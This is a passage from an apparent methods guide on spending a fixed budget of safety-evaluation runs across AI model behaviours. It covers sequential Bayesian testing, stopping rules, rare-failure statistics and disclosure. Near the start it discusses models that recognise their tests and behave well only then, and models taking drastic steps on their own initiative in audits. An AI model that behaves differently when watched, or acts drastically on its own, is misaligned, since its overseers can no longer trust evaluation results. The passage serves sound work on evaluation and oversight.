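| Adaptive search | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Outside the list | 500 | 500 | 1,500 |

When people agree on severity and have good records of use, the evaluator can rely on the weights and move runs from the minimum reserved for each behaviour to the behaviours that could do the most harm. New abilities or tools make a model's old failure rates and behaviour lists less reliable, so more of the budget should go to random audits and to searching for unlisted behaviours.

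If the model recognises its tests, moving runs between the four parts doesn't help. If it recognises 80% of them and behaves well each time, the upper limit on its failure rate after 300 clean runs is 5% rather than 1%. The evaluator would do better to use fewer, more realistic runs, such as replayed conversations. For agents, Meridian Labs offers Dish, a Petri add-on developed with AISI that puts the tested model inside real agent software with that software's own instructions and tools.

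A lower failure rate in a more realistic test can mean that the model missed the chance to misbehave. In Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote the seed instructions and added a filter for implausible auditor messages, and signs of test awareness in Claude models fell by a median of 47%. But several models also took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, apparently because they missed the opportunity now that it was surrounded by ordinary material.

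### Sequential testing

The evaluator doesn't have to spend each part of the budget in full. In sequential testing, the results so far determine where the next run goes and when to stop.

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, describe how to choose which prompt to run next when estimating, for example, how many harmful prompts a model refuses more than 80% of the time. They keep a Beta distribution for each prompt's refusal rate, as in Thompson sampling, and use it to calculate γ, the probability that the rate is 80% or lower. The uncertainty about that prompt is γ(1 − γ), which is largest when γ is one half. They next run the prompt for which another run should reduce this uncertainty most.

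Suppose the model has refused one prompt five times out of five and another 20 times out of 20, and both started at Beta(1, 1). For the prompt with five tries, γ is 0.8⁶, or 26%, and one more run should reduce the uncertainty by about 0.016. For the prompt with 20 tries, γ is 0.8²¹, or 0.9%, and one more run should reduce the uncertainty by only 0.00007, which is less than 1/200 as much.

On two agent benchmarks, this method needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than testing every prompt equally. It saved almost nothing on JailbreakBench with a threshold of 95%, because the model refused nearly all prompts and it took many runs to show that each prompt's refusal rate was above 95%. With thresholds of 80% or lower, the saving was 54% to 84%. So sequential testing saves the most when a few runs are enough to reach a verdict on most prompts, and it saves much less when the required reliability is very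 high.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes an AISI program that stops testing once an estimate is precise enough, by default when a 97% interval is less than five percentage points wide. In nine trials of about 2,000 planned runs, it would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the runs and changed the average score by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A five-point interval is far too wide for rare failures. In a simple version of the rule that starts from Beta(1, 1), testing can stop after 68 runs without a failure, but a behaviour that fails 0.1% of the time has a 93% chance of passing all 68. Pilditch's program therefore has a cautious setting for very low rates, which requires an interval a fifth as wide. On simulated data with a true rate of 0.65%, the ordinary rule ended testing after 120 runs with an estimate of 2.7%, and the cautious rule ended it after 910 with an estimate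 of 0.8%.

In that simulation, the caution applied to any estimate below 10%, but the program's default threshold is 1%. The estimate after 120 runs was 2.7%, so the program would probably have stopped there with the default setting as well. The caution also applies only to scores near zero. If an evaluator records a safe reply as 1 and a failure as 0, scores will be near 1 when failures are rare, and the caution won't apply. The unwanted behaviour should therefore be scored as 1.

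### Checking the results early

Checking results repeatedly and stopping when they look decisive can produce false conclusions. In a simulation from *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026), researchers tested six equally good models and checked the ranking 200 times along the way. Standard methods that should be wrong at most 5% of the time falsely found a difference in 30% to 51% of runs. With a single planned check, the same methods were wrong less than 4% of the time.

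In theory, Bayesian estimates need no correction for repeated checks, because they depend only on the data and the starting assumptions. But those assumptions affect how accurate the estimates are in practice. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so about 80% of the time.

Another solution is to use an error margin that holds at every check. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives one. After n runs, the margin is

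r = √[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n)]

where δ is the acceptable chance of error. The evaluator stops when the observed failure rate plus r is at or below the company's limit, or when the rate minus r is above it.

With a limit of 1% and δ at 5%, a model that fails 20% of its runs would be clearly over the limit after about 80 runs. A model that never fails would need about 32,000 runs to be clearly under it, roughly a hundred times as many as under the rule of three. The formula requires so many because it doesn't account for how little results vary when failures are rare. Planning a few checks in advance requires far fewer runs. With five checks and an accepted 1% chance of error at each, an evaluator needs about 460 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of 1%.

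### When more runs can't change the decision

Suppose a company decides in advance to hold back a release if at least ten of 1,000 runs fail. If the tenth failure comes on run 240, the remaining 760 runs can't change the decision. Stopping there needs no statistical correction for having looked early, because the decision is the same as it would have been after all 1,000 runs. But a model with no failures isn't certain to pass until run 991, so this rule rarely saves the evaluator much money unless the model is bad.

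A looser rule is to stop when no *plausible* result would change the decision. If one of the first 600 runs has failed, at least nine of the last 400 would have to fail to hold back the release. Even if the true failure rate were 0.5%, three times the rate so far, the chance of that many failures would be about 0.02%. The evaluator could reasonably use those 400 runs for something else.

Stopping for this reason means that the rest of the test is not worth running, but the model may still be unsafe. This matters most for rare failures, because a short test will often miss them and leave a clean record.

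| True failure rate | 50 clean runs | 300 clean runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | practically none |
| 1% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |

Moving on after 50 clean runs works well for failures common enough to appear within 50 runs. For a rare, severe failure such as deleting a customer's data, it would nearly always end the test too soon. The number of clean runs should depend on the highest failure rate the company could tolerate. If that is one deletion in 10,000 opportunities, the test needs 30,000 clean runs by the rule of three, which is three times the whole budget in the example.

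If the tests can't settle the question, the evaluator should still stop and report that they can't. The money could go to forecasting from the worst prompts or to counting near misses.

### What to disclose

Others can judge a division of the budget only if they know how the evaluator made it. A short table would cover most of what they need to know about the 10,000 runs. The entries here are invented.

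| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviours considered | 34, of which 20 tested, 8 dropped as duplicates and 6 dropped for lack of a usable test |
| Runs per behaviour | 300 to 1,550, with a figure for each |
| Attempts per prompt | One in the floor, up to 20 in the search |
| Selection rule | Equal floor, then severity × exposure, with weights published before testing |
| Stopping rule | Checks planned after 100, 200 and 300 runs |
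| Failures found by search | 7 of 11 kinds, with rates measured on fresh scenarios |

More prompts cause a failure when each gets more attempts, so *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) recommends fixing the number of attempts per prompt in advance and reporting results at that number.

The total number of runs can mislead in a similar way. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) compared several ways of filtering training data, using 1,500 Petri audits for each way, with 100 audits for each of 15 kinds of failure. Scores within a kind tended to be similar, so the audits were worth fewer than 1,500 independent tests. The researchers acknowledged this and didn't claim that their filter was better than no filtering, although the filter's average score was slightly lower.

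Dropped tests are the hardest omission for an outsider to detect. Suppose a behaviour fails 1% of the time and a company tries five versions of a 100-run test. There is a 90% chance that at least one version will show no failures, and a report of that version alone would look reassuring. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) kept 101 of Petri's 173 seed instructions and 8 of its 38 scoring scales, and it lists what was kept and why. One criterion was that a scale had to show differences between models. That is sensible for a comparison, but it would also remove a scale on which every model did badly, and readers can see this only because the paper states the rule.

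Formal guidance is still limited. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. Early in 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as only beginning to emerge. In July, government institutes from several countries went further in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It advises evaluators to state what a test leaves out and to record each change they make to it between runs, along with the effect on the results. But it excludes tests of propensities, and so leaves out most of the behaviours a safety evaluator has to choose among.

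Published prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then pass because it has seen the test. This is the best objection to full disclosure, and a good reason to keep the prompts private or show them only to an outside reviewer. The objection does not apply to the number of runs, the list of dropped behaviours or the selection rule, since none of these would help a model pass.
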